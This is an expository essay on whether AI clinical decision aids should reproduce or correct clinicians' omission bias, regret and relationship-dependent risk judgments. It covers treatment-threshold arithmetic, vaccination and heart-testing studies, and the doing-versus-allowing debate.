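# Should AI decision aids inherit or correct clinicians' omission bias and relational risk judgments?

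## What omission bias, anticipated regret and relational risk judgments are

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action, or to judge it less harshly. A physician shows it when she withholds a treatment because it might injure the patient, even though withholding it is more dangerous. Her view of a risk can also depend on her relationship with the patient, such as whether the patient is a stranger or someone she has looked after for twenty years. Both tendencies matter for AI decision aids, which are software that estimates risk or recommends a clinical action, from simple risk scores to language models that clinicians or patients consult. Developers build these aids partly from clinicians' records, ratings and notes, so the aids may reproduce clinicians' habits along with their knowledge. People disagree about whether that would be a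 defect.

### A suspected clot

A 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. He may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but his scans are inconclusive. The physician can wait or give him an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting. An untreated clot may kill him, but the drug can cause fatal bleeding even if he has no clot. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012) analysed this choice in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*. They put the death rate from an embolism at 25% if untreated and 2.5% to 7.5% with heparin, a common anticoagulant. They estimated the risk of life-threatening bleeding at 5% in their worst case.

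Physicians do treat on suspicion. *Advancements in Pulmonary Embolism Management*, a 2025 review, advises starting anticoagulants without delay when the clinical probability of a clot is intermediate or high, while tests are still under way. *Preemptive anticoagulation during antenatal pulmonary embolism diagnostics in a community setting* summarizes British guidance for pregnant women, which is to treat a suspected clot until tests exclude it, but to consider waiting until tests confirm it if the woman is at risk of bleeding. So a physician who waits because this man has a bleeding ulcer may be weighing the harms correctly.

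A clinician with omission bias waits to give anticoagulants because she counts a death from bleeding, which would be her doing, as worse than a death from the clot. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, cite a case report in which the doctors of a 15-year-old reflected afterwards that they had judged the risk of a bleed from anticoagulants to be worse than the risk that a clot would grow and reach the lungs.

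Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron devised a test of omission bias that gives better evidence than hindsight about one patient. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes the test. Participants imagine a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine prevents the disease, but its side effects kill some number of children between 0 and 10 per 10,000, and participants say at which numbers they would vaccinate. A parent who refuses when the vaccine would kill 5 accepts twice the risk of death to avoid causing a death. Because the outcome is death either way, only how the death comes about can explain the refusal. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that researchers have since found the same preference among patients and among guardians who decide for children.

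### Terms that sit close to omission bias

An error of omission is a failure to do what the situation called for, whatever the reason. A physician who never thinks of a clot, or who misreads the scan, can make this error without omission bias. A biased physician can also be right to wait if the chance of a clot is tiny, and an unbiased one would then wait too. Counting untreated patients therefore does not measure the bias.

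Status quo bias is a preference for the present state or plan, whether or not keeping it takes an act. In the emergency department, it favors the same choice as omission bias, since giving no drug takes no act and keeps the current state. The two biases can conflict later. Suppose the man did have a clot, has taken anticoagulants for six months, and now must either continue or stop. If the pharmacy renews his prescription automatically, continuing takes no act, and both biases favor it. If the prescription lapses unless the physician renews it, omission bias favors letting it lapse, while status quo bias favors renewal. These two versions are paired frames, meaning that they describe the same case with the same outcomes, but doing nothing continues the drug in one and stops it in the other.

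Samuelson and Zeckhauser introduced the term status quo bias, and Ritov and Baron objected that it conflated a preference for the current state with a reluctance to act. *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance* reviews Ritov and Baron's three experiments, in which people showed omission bias whether or not changing the status quo required action. When both options required an act, or neither did, the experiments found no consistent status quo bias. One explanation is that people treat inaction as the normal case and compare an act with what would have happened without it. They would then blame someone for an act that makes things worse but see a harmful omission as neutral.

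Commission bias, also called action bias, is a preference for acting when not acting would be as good or better. Hartjes, Richir and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, illustrate it with a hospital resident who sees a patient with painful urination and flank pain, but no fever and stable vital signs. The resident missed a kidney infection a few weeks earlier and does not want to miss another, so he treats the patient for one. Their example of omission bias is a doctor who withholds antibiotics for fear of resistance or other harm from the drug. The same doctor can show one bias with antibiotics and the other with anticoagulants. Hartjes and colleagues also warn that such labels are often explanations after the fact and are hard to apply to a single episode.

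### Regret, before and after

Anticipated regret, the regret a person expects to feel if a choice turns out badly, drove the resident's decision. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, distinguish regret of omission, felt over a benefit the patient did not get, from regret of commission, felt over a needless and harmful treatment. They leave regret after the event out of their model, reasoning that doctors cannot reverse most medical decisions.

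Anticipated regret may thus cause omission bias or, equally, a bias toward acting. A physician whose last patient bled to death on anticoagulants will probably fear the drug, while one whose last patient died of a clot she had dismissed will probably fear waiting. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and their coauthors note that anticipating regret tends to make people decide more carefully, so the feeling does not always distort judgment.

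Agent-regret is regret at having caused harm by an act that was not wrong. If the physician gives the anticoagulant on good grounds, but the man turns out to have had no clot and dies of a hemorrhage, she made no mistake. Yet she may feel that she killed him, in a way that a colleague reading the chart does not. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, came close to measuring this. They interviewed 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients who seem to have tuberculosis despite a negative sputum test. On a scale where regret over a natural death was 1, the median regret was 4 for a death from failing to treat, 3 for a death from unjustified treatment and 1 for a death from justified treatment, but at least a quarter of the physicians rated the last at 2 or higher.

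### The treatment threshold

Whether the physician should wait depends on how likely the clot is. Call that probability p. Let B be the net benefit of treating the sick, meaning how much better off a patient with a clot is with the drug than without it. Let H be the net harm of treating the well. Treating instead of waiting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain is

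pB − (1 − p)H.

This is positive when p exceeds H/(B + H). That value is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treatment is expected to do more good than harm. Dividing the numerator and denominator by H gives 1/(1 + r), where r = B/H is the cost ratio, the weight given to a missed case relative to an unnecessary treatment. The threshold is 50% when r = 1 and 10% when r = 9.

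*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out the approach for doctors who can also order a test, which adds a second threshold. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the testing threshold, treats without a test above the treatment threshold, and tests in between (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, 2015). No useful tests remain for the man in the emergency department, so his doctor needs only one threshold.

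For a suspected lung clot, Djulbegovic and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the treatment threshold lies between 1.6% and 22.2%, using benefit-to-harm ratios of 60.8 and 3.5. (The paper gives the smallest bleeding harm as 0.037%, but a ratio of 60.8 fits 0.37%.) Yet they reported that most experts at the time recommended anticoagulants only when the probability of a clot exceeded 95%. They suggested that regret explains the gap, and in a regret-based version of the formula the two anticipated regrets replace B and H. Newer advice to start treatment at intermediate probability is much closer to the calculated range, though it concerns treatment while tests are still running, which is a smaller commitment.

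An invented example shows what a change of weights costs. Let B = 10 and H = 1, in any unit of health. The threshold is 1/11, about 9%. Now let a clinician count harm by treatment three times over. Her threshold rises to 3/13, about 23%. Send her 1,000 patients who each have a 15% chance of disease, and she treats none of them. Had she treated them all, the 150 sick ones would have gained 10 units each and the 850 well ones would have lost 1 each:

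150 × 10 − 850 × 1 = 650 units of net benefit.

Her patients lose all of it. By her own weights, however, she did well, because treating everyone would have scored 1,500 − 2,550 = −1,050. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the factor of three is a mistake or a conviction about what a doctor may do to people, and much of the disagreement over decision aids is about that question.

Commission bias causes the opposite harm, overtreatment. A clinician who gives missed cases double weight has a cost ratio of 20 and a treatment threshold just under 5%. If she sees 1,000 patients at 5% risk, she treats them all, at a net loss of 450 units.

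*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a multiplier of this sort to the formula so that it can reflect a patient's or physician's values. In that version, the drug harms both sick and healthy people. Tripling the harm therefore also reduces B, and the threshold in the invented example would be 27% instead of 23%.

They also found that the classic formula counts an event twice when a risk score predicts that event, such as a second clot, rather than a disease the patient already has. The event is then both the thing to predict and the harm to prevent. They recommend taking the underlying condition as certain and treating when the risk of the event without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the treatment's relative risk reduction. If a drug prevents 80% of second clots, and its side effects are as bad as 2 clots per 100 patients, the threshold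 is 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%.

A clinician with ordinary weights can withhold treatment from the same 1,000 patients if she misjudges their risk as 8%, and the records would look identical. Sreeramareddy and colleagues show how hard it is to separate a doctor's estimates from her weights. When asked for gut ratings, their physicians rated a missed case of tuberculosis as three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, which gives a treatment threshold of 25%. Published data on death and illness gave a ratio of 16 and a threshold of 5.9%. The physicians' own estimates of death and illness gave a ratio of 33 and a threshold of 2.9%, even though they overestimated deaths from treatment about eightfold. The same doctors therefore had a threshold of 25% or 2.9% depending on how they were asked, and it is not obvious which an aid should copy, if either.

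### Relational risk judgments

A relational risk judgment is an estimate of risk, or a view of how much risk is acceptable, that changes with the clinician's relationship to the patient. If the physician has known the man with chest pain for twenty years, three things can happen, which the threshold formula helps to distinguish.

Her estimate of the risk, p, may change. She knows that he never complains, so when he comes in at all, she raises the probability of a clot from 15% to 25%. Her knowledge of him may be good evidence that a stranger would lack, or the increase may just reflect worry. She may instead underrate the danger because she cannot bear to think of him dying. One can check such estimates, at least across many patients, by counting how many turned out to have clots.

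Her tolerance for risk may change while p stays at 15%. She would accept a small chance of a fatal bleed in a stranger, but not in him. This changes the relative weight she gives the two harms, and therefore her threshold. Counting clots can't show that this change is wrong, because it isn't a prediction. We can only ask whether a doctor may weigh the same harm differently for different patients, and whether this patient would weigh the harms as she does.

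Or she may be concerned for the relationship itself. If he bleeds on a drug that she talked him into, he may stop trusting her and stay away the next time he is ill. This outcome is separate from the clot and the bleed, and it could be counted explicitly in B or H if anyone could estimate its size. Her concern can serve the patient, who needs a doctor he will go back to, or it can serve mainly the doctor, who would like to avoid a painful conversation.

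### How an aid could take on a tendency

Clinicians already use these tools on a large scale. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* covers research published in October 2026 on OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. OpenEvidence's monthly active users among US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of their queries, and treatment and management came up far more often than diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 556,200 of the 952,008 clinicians in the study were physicians and that three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence.

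The American Medical Association polled 1,692 physicians at the start of 2026, and more than 80% reported using AI professionally (*2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 2026). That figure overstates the use of decision aids, because much of the work is paperwork. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 39% use AI to summarize research and standards of care, and 17% use it to assist with diagnosis.

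A tendency could pass from clinicians, or from people at large, into an aid by four routes:

- Recorded decisions. If developers train an aid to predict what physicians did, and those physicians withheld anticoagulants at 15% risk, the aid will tend to recommend withholding them at 15%.
- Clinician feedback, meaning the ratings, rankings or scoring rubrics that clinicians write and developers use to train or grade a model. Raters may mark down an answer that risks a bleed more heavily than one that risks a missed clot.
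- General text. Language models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, and if people in general write about harm by acting as worse than harm by standing by, a model can absorb that without seeing a single medical record.
- The prompt. A physician may type that her patient is a frail man she has known for years and that she is reluctant to thin his blood. The aid then receives her judgment mixed in with the facts.

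Each of these is a hypothesis to test on actual systems, since training can also weaken or reverse patterns in the data. They also need different fixes. Better training records, for example, would not correct the effect of a leading prompt. An aid that recommends treatment applies a cost ratio, even if nobody specified one, while an aid that reports only a probability leaves the cost ratio to the user.

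Developers and hospitals could respond to these tendencies in three main ways. They could correct them, so that an aid counts equal harms equally and gives the same estimate whoever is asking. They could keep them, on the view that a doctor's special reluctance to cause harm and her attachment to particular patients are part of good medicine. Or they could openly state the weights the aid uses and let patients or institutions set them.

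## The case for correcting clinicians' tendencies

Suppose the physician in the emergency department decides to wait because she dreads causing a fatal bleed, even though the chance of a clot is well above the treatment threshold. The man dies of the clot. Waiting spared her the regret of causing a death by treatment, but nobody asked him whether he would accept a greater risk of dying for that reason.

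In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) consider a starker choice between killing 5 people and letting 10 die, all drawn at random from one population. Each member of the population is twice as likely to die if the chooser does nothing, so each would want the chooser to act. Killing 5 may well feel worse than letting 10 die, but the chooser has that feeling, not the people who die. Ritov and Baron therefore call an appeal to regret "a kind of selfishness". They also doubt that the regret is inevitable, since someone who came to see acts and omissions differently might stop feeling it.

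In everyday life there are good reasons to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) list several in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. People who fail to prevent harm often don't know about it, and they usually intend less harm than people who cause it. Causing harm also tends to take more effort, which is a sign of stronger intent. None of these differences exists between the physician's two options. She knows both risks, she wants the man to live whichever she chooses, and a prescription takes little effort.

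The argument for correcting these tendencies is stronger when software gives the advice. A physician who makes a choice to avoid regret at least feels relief, but a risk model feels no regret. If developers train it to copy her choices, later patients are worse off because of a feeling the model never had. The doctor who reads its advice may still fear a bleed, and she can act on that fear. But if the advice already reflects other doctors' fear, hers is added to theirs, and both make the patient's care worse.

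This argument assumes that when knowledge and intention are equal, the difference between acting and not acting has no moral weight in itself. Spranca and colleagues take that view from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett and from utilitarians such as Peter Singer. They say that philosophers who disagree ultimately rely on intuitions about cases, which are what is in doubt. They also define a bias as a way of thinking that keeps us from achieving our goals, so a person can have a bias and still defend it after reflection. A physician could answer that one of her goals is not to kill anyone, and that waiting achieves it. The definition can't settle that dispute, but her patient is still more likely to die if she waits.

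Applied to relational risk judgments, the argument is that two patients with the same condition should get the same risk estimate, whichever doctor treats them. The estimate can still include what a doctor has learned about a patient over twenty years. If he never complains, that fact belongs in the estimate, and any doctor who enters it should get the same number. But the estimate should not change because she worries about him more than about her next patient. A doctor who weighs the same harms differently for different patients when deciding how much risk to accept treats some of them worse, possibly the one she cares about most. For example, if she can't bear to risk a bleed in a man she has known for twenty years, his clot goes untreated.

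### The founding experiments

Researchers first studied omission bias in laypeople, mostly with hypothetical cases, and only later in physicians. Spranca and colleagues asked 57 students about John, a club tennis player who will play the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when Lendl orders it on his own. Thirty-seven students (65%) rated staying silent as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as more immoral.

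Perhaps the students thought that a man who speaks up is keener to do harm. Spranca and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which John is just about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of the 33 people who judged his intentions the same in both endings, 10 still rated the recommendation as worse, and none rated the silence as worse. The effect survived, though in under a third of them instead of two-thirds. (The question had also changed, so the two shares are not strictly comparable.)

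Unlike John, physicians who withhold a drug are not cheats. A later experiment by the same team is closer to clinical practice. In its scenario, an infection has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a procedure that prevents this has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Forty-eight people rated both options from −100 to 100 in the roles of a physician, a patient and a public health official, then did so again with the two risks swapped.

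| Physician's role | Mean rating of doing nothing | Mean rating of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing riskier (20% against 15%) | −38 | 53 |
| Treating riskier (20% against 15%) | 63 | −52 |

Most people preferred the less dangerous option, but inaction scored 16 points higher than action across all the roles and both versions. People preferred the more dangerous inaction in 13% of comparisons and the more dangerous treatment in only 2%. One of them explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

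The gap was 14 points when people imagined themselves as the patient, about as large as the 11 points in the physician's role. This complicates the case for correction, because some people hold this preference about their own bodies and not every patient would want the physician to act. That is a good reason to ask the man in the emergency department what he wants, but not to build the preference into an aid that will advise on everyone.

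Ritov and Baron's vaccination task measures omission bias by how many deaths among vaccinated children people will accept. The disease kills 10 in 10,000 children, so someone who cares only about survival should accept a vaccine that kills up to 9. In one experiment with 20 people, the average limit was about 5.5, and it was much the same for a decision about their own child as for a law covering all children. Ritov and Baron then described a vaccine that causes no deaths but sometimes fails, so some vaccinated children still die of the disease. The average limit rose to 7.1, although the two versions differ only in the cause of death and a vaccinated child's risk of dying is the same for any given number of deaths.

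Even with a vaccine that could not kill, people stopped about two deaths short of 9, so roughly half of the original shortfall has some other source. A reluctance to cause death can explain the rest.

Missing information made people even more reluctant to vaccinate. When Ritov and Baron added that the vaccine's victims would all be among 100 susceptible children in 10,000, whom no available test could identify, the limit for a person's own child fell to about 4.4. It fell to 3.2 when they attributed the susceptibility to a chemical in the body. The overall risk had not changed, and nobody could act on the new fact. This matters for decision aids because clinicians always know of some test they can't run.

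*Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) examined regret more directly by varying whether the person deciding on a vaccine would learn the outcome. People tolerated less risk from the vaccine when they expected to find out. In a case about fetal testing, they accepted less risk of miscarriage when the test they chose might miss a disorder that a different test would have caught. Whether a parent will learn the outcome doesn't affect the child's chance of survival, so among the early experiments, the vaccine result best supports the claim that patients can be put at greater risk for someone else's peace of mind. If physicians are similar, they will be warier of harms they expect to hear about. A doctor is likely to notice a bleed on the ward but may never hear about a clot that kills a patient at home a month later.

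Jamison, Yay and Feldman later repeated one of the 1991 experiments with 313 participants in *Omission bias*, and people again judged harm by commission to be more immoral than harm by omission. Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. On average, judgments of acts and omissions differed by a little under half a standard deviation (g = 0.45). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be slight or fairly large. Some of their tests suggested publication bias, but the effect survived most corrections for it. The effect was also stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, so 0.45 probably overstates the bias in the decisions an aid would support.

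### Omission, bias or regret?

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that earlier vaccination studies had not shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. They gave new questionnaires to 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults. In both groups, a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the vaccine was as risky as the disease. They attributed the earlier results partly to how researchers had asked the question.

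Ritov and Baron's data give this complaint some support. When they fixed the vaccine's death rate at 10 per 100,000 and asked 40 people how deadly the flu would have to be before they vaccinated, the average answer was 2,584 per 100,000, a ratio of more than 250 to 1. In the original format, the ratio was less than 2 to 1. A few extreme answers may have inflated the average, but a developer who wanted to subtract omission bias from an aid would not know which ratio to use.

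Connolly and Reb found that people's intentions followed the regret they expected to feel, which pushed some toward the vaccine and others away from it. Few mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data that again showed omission bias, using methods they considered sound. But they conceded that some of their subjects had the opposite bias, toward action, and that whether harm was caused directly or indirectly seemed to matter more than whether someone acted. If so, a physician might fear a bleed even when the anticoagulant prescription renews automatically, because the drug would still be the direct cause.

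They also argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of doctors have it. That is plainly right for those doctors' patients, but it is less clear for an aid trained on thousands of clinicians, where the minority's reluctance to act would be diluted and might be offset by colleagues who lean toward acting.

If Connolly and Reb are right about regret, the case for correction mostly still holds, but the tendency to correct is clinicians' avoidance of regret. A physician who gives anticoagulants to a man with almost no chance of a clot, because she could not forgive herself for missing one, is also protecting herself while exposing him to a risk of bleeding. Correction would then mean removing the influence of regret on decisions both to treat and to withhold treatment. An aid that only pushed doctors to treat more would make some of their decisions worse.

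One null result suggests that omission bias does not come from perceiving or remembering a vaccine's side effects as worse than the disease's symptoms. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* reports an experiment in which 202 women imagined that their one-year-old was ill, some from a vaccine's side effects and others from the disease it prevents. They rated the same 24 symptoms, such as vomiting and wheezing, for severity, and later tried to recall them. The cause made no difference to their ratings or recall. Similarly, Connolly and Reb had found that 60% of their participants rated side effects and disease symptoms as equally serious, and only 8% thought the side effects more serious.

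People may therefore agree on how bad a harm is and still shrink from causing it. This suggests that developers who rely on clinician feedback should ask clinicians how bad each outcome would be and compute the recommendation from their answers, rather than ask which recommendation they prefer. However, the evidence comes from laypeople's judgments about vaccines. An earlier study by Brown, Kroll and colleagues also found that people put most symptoms in a milder category when a disease caused them than when a vaccine did.

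### Training on outcomes

A developer who accepts the case for correction needs to train the aid on something other than clinicians' decisions, most obviously patients' outcomes. In the example of the 1,000 patients with a 15% chance of disease, the doctor treats none of them because she gives the harm of treatment triple weight. An aid trained to predict her decisions will learn to advise against treatment, whereas one trained to predict who turned out to be ill will report a 15% risk, which is above the 9% treatment threshold that follows from counting harms equally.

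Medical records often contain no outcome. A clot usually gets into the chart only if someone scans for it. If a physician treats a patient, nobody sees what would have happened without treatment, and if she sends him home, he may fall ill somewhere else. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that health data measure both patients' characteristics and their outcomes imperfectly, and that algorithms trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. If doctors seldom look for heart disease in a group of patients, the records will show little of it in that group, and the aid will learn to rate them as low-risk.

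Leaving out the untested patients doesn't solve the problem. Doctors decide whom to test partly by things the database doesn't record, such as how ill someone looks. An untested patient may match a tested one on every recorded variable and still be much healthier.

### Heart-attack testing

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found a way to deal with this for heart attacks. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery in 2.9% of the visits, using either a stress test or cardiac catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. About 15% of the tested patients later got a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using 16,405 variables available at the start of a visit. They then checked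 it on patients who were not in the training data.

Over-testing was the easier error to establish, because tested patients have results. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing looked worthwhile on average, at $89,714 per year of life gained, but it cost about $1.35 million in the lowest-risk fifth. Of all tests, 62% exceeded a limit of $150,000 per year of life gained.

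To study under-testing, Mullainathan and Obermeyer had to account for patients who had no test results. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group. If the model was right about the untested high-risk patients, testing them would have found 2,738 more positives, compared with the 266 found by the actual tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible and could show part of the reason. Doctors had seen electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, which were not available to the model. Adding the ECGs, where they existed, lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. A developer who trusted the first model would have mistaken decisions informed by the ECGs for errors.

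So they used the model only to pick out groups where doctors might be wrong, then counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and delayed diagnoses of a blockage or heart damage in those patients over the next 30 days. Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had such an event, below the 2% at which common clinical rules recommend considering a test. They also sorted the untested patients by risk, using cutoffs that divided tested patients into tenths. The rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next. These two groups made up under 1% of untested patients, but the rate was above 2% in the top four groups, which together made up 6.9%.

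Doctors apparently failed to suspect a heart problem in some high-risk patients, rather than recognizing the danger and holding back because the patients were too frail for invasive treatment. The researchers excluded patients with signs of frailty, then looked at those who had not even had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give to almost anyone with a suspected heart problem. The high-risk patients in that group still had an event rate of 4.3%.

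The most direct evidence came from a natural experiment. Some triage shifts sent more patients for testing than others, and patients did not choose their shift. On average, more testing had no detectable effect on health. But for the highest-risk patients, arriving during one of the shifts that tested most rather than one that tested least cut mortality over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

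The same methods classified 52.6% of tests as over-testing in a national sample of 4.4 million Medicare visits, which lacked ECGs and shift data. The number of untested patients who should have been tested was at least 17.9% of the number tested.

This is strong evidence that an aid can improve on doctors' decisions, but it is not evidence of omission bias. A doctor who gave too much weight to the harm of testing would fail to test some patients who needed it, but she would not also test hundreds of people who had almost nothing to gain. If she judged risks correctly and gave that harm the same excess weight for every patient, she would err only by testing too little. Errors in both directions imply that doctors misjudged the risk itself. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs of how they misjudged it. The model that best predicted doctors' testing used 49 variables, while the one that best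 predicted test results used 224. Doctors also relied too heavily on chest pain and other textbook symptoms. They tested women and older people slightly more than their risk warranted, and Hispanic patients slightly less. These differences bear on the demand that equal risks get equal estimates, but they don't show how well the doctors knew any of their patients.

On shifts with less testing, doctors ordered fewer useful tests as well as fewer wasteful ones. They tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on the shifts with the most testing, but only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3%. An aid that made doctors generally more or less willing to act would therefore reduce one error and increase the other, while an aid that improved their risk estimates could reduce both. In a conservative simulation of optimal testing, the total number of tests fell by 47%,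 and 29% of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors had not been testing.

Even this model depended partly on clinicians' decisions. The records did not show directly whether a test had found a blockage, so the researchers counted a test as positive if a cardiologist then chose to treat the patient with a stent or surgery. They argue that if cardiologists treated patients too readily, tests would look more useful than they were, so the results would understate over-testing, not exaggerate it. The evidence of under-testing doesn't depend on stents. But an aid built from the same data, with treatment standing in for a positive test, would still inherit the cardiologists' habits.

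A developer can train an aid to estimate risk from patients' outcomes, but those outcomes don't determine how heavily to weigh one kind of error against another. Mullainathan and Obermeyer needed a price for a year of life to call a test wasteful. They called a patient under-tested using a 2% limit borrowed from clinical rules, without assuming that it was the best one.

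## The case for keeping clinicians' tendencies

A doctor who weighs harm from treatment three times as heavily as harm from not treating may have a reason for it. The case for correction assumes that when she knows both risks and means well, it makes no moral difference which one comes from her own act. People who want decision aids to keep clinicians' tendencies can reject that assumption, or they can accept it and defend something else, such as the doctor's regret, her loyalty to a particular patient or the knowledge behind her caution.

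### Doing harm and allowing it

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the philosopher Philippa Foot compared two cases in which several people can be saved only if one person dies. In the first, a doctor has one large dose of a scarce drug. One patient needs all of it and five others need a fifth each, and Foot thought the doctor should save the five. In the second, doctors could save several people by killing a man and making a serum from his body, which almost everyone thinks they must not do. Foot argued that the cases differ because the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The doctor with the scarce drug only has to choose whom to help, while the doctors who want the serum would have to injure one person to help the others.

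Foot later distinguished starting a harmful sequence of events from letting one already under way run its course. The distinction applies to the man in the emergency department. If he has a clot, it was there before the physician met him, whereas a bleed would begin with her drug.

Other philosophers have tried to explain why the line between doing and allowing harm should matter. Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that a person's body and life are his own only if he has the main say over what others do to them. If doctors could kill him whenever that did more good overall, he would be a resource for other people to use. Fiona Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), adds that people need some freedom to keep what is theirs. Someone who had to give up a kidney, or all his time, whenever a stranger needed it would hardly own either. Woollard therefore pairs a strict ban on doing harm with a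 permission to allow some harm.

These explanations don't apply well to the suspected clot. They give reasons to protect people from being sacrificed for others, but here both risks fall on the same man. If he understands the risks and agrees to the drug, the physician respects his say over his own body by giving him the drug. She also doesn't need a permission to allow harm, since writing a prescription requires almost nothing of her and treating him is her job.

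A defender of these tendencies could reply that some patients are unconscious or too ill to consent. Giving such a patient a dangerous drug that nobody has authorized seems to need more justification than withholding it. This reply has some merit, but it supports asking what the patient would have wanted, and many people would want the option that gives them the better chance of living.

A defender could also object that treating all 1,000 patients in the invented example, each with a 15% chance of disease, harms 850 healthy people to help 150 sick ones. That looks more like Foot's serum case. But nobody knows in advance who is sick, so each patient has the same reason to want treatment. The objection is stronger when an aid groups together patients with identifiable differences, for example by recommending anticoagulants to people with ulcers because the average patient benefits.

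Someone who accepts the distinction still has to decide how much weight to give it. An absolute ban on risking death by treatment would rule out surgery and most strong drugs. A weaker rule needs a numerical weight, and neither Quinn nor Woollard gives one, such as a factor of two or three, that a developer could use to set a treatment threshold.

Medicine has its own version in the principle of non-maleficence, often quoted by doctors as "first, do no harm". Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made it one of four principles in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, alongside beneficence, respect for autonomy and justice. They don't always rank it above the duty to benefit patients. The principle can't forbid surgery, even though surgeons cut people open. If it means only that treatment should do more good than harm, it agrees with the ordinary treatment threshold and gives no extra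 weight to harm caused by acting.

The dispute over withholding and withdrawing treatment is a test case for whether the difference between acting and not acting matters in medicine. A doctor who switches off a ventilator acts, while one who never starts it does not, but in both cases the patient dies of his disease. The American Medical Association says in its code of ethics that the two may feel different but are ethically the same. Beauchamp and Childress agree, and warn that a doctor who feels unable to stop a treatment may be reluctant to try it. A doctor might likewise be reluctant to start the anticoagulant if she expects to find it hard to stop after six months.

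Some defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm count certain actions as allowing it. Jeff McMahan argued in 1993 that a person lets someone die, rather than killing him, when he withdraws aid that he was providing himself and would have to keep providing. On that view, a doctor who switches off a ventilator allows the patient to die, but a greedy relative who sneaks in and flips the same switch kills the patient. Because this distinction depends on more than whether someone physically acted, a decision aid that penalized every active step would not follow it.

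Laypeople may see a difference that the medical association rejects in its code. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments. In one, 830 people read about a dying patient who felt he was suffocating and repeatedly asked for help to die. They approved more of a doctor who never started a respirator, or who gave pain relief that turned out to be fatal, than of one who removed the respirator or sedated the patient to death. However, the test combined the respirator and drug cases, and in the main sample the difference became significant only after the researchers dropped one of their six questions.

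### Regret as part of good practice

Bernard Williams introduced agent-regret with the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Bystanders will try to console the driver, but Williams thought they would have doubts about him if he recovered too easily. He should feel something that they don't, because he was the one driving.

Gavin Enck and Beth Condley applied the idea of agent-regret to medicine in *Agent-Regret in Healthcare* (2025). In one of their cases, a nurse harms a patient with a mislabeled drug, though she did nothing wrong. They advise colleagues to acknowledge her part in what happened rather than console her by playing it down. They draw on *Agent-Regret, Accidents, and Respect* (2022), in which Wojtowicz connects agent-regret to people's understanding of themselves as having done particular things.

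A defender of clinicians' caution can argue that good doctors would feel that they had caused a fatal bleed if it came from a drug they prescribed. A doctor disposed to feel that way will also dread the bleed beforehand, and the dread will make her slower to prescribe. On this view, some extra caution comes with having doctors who care about what they do to people, and a developer who removes it from an aid treats part of good character as an error.

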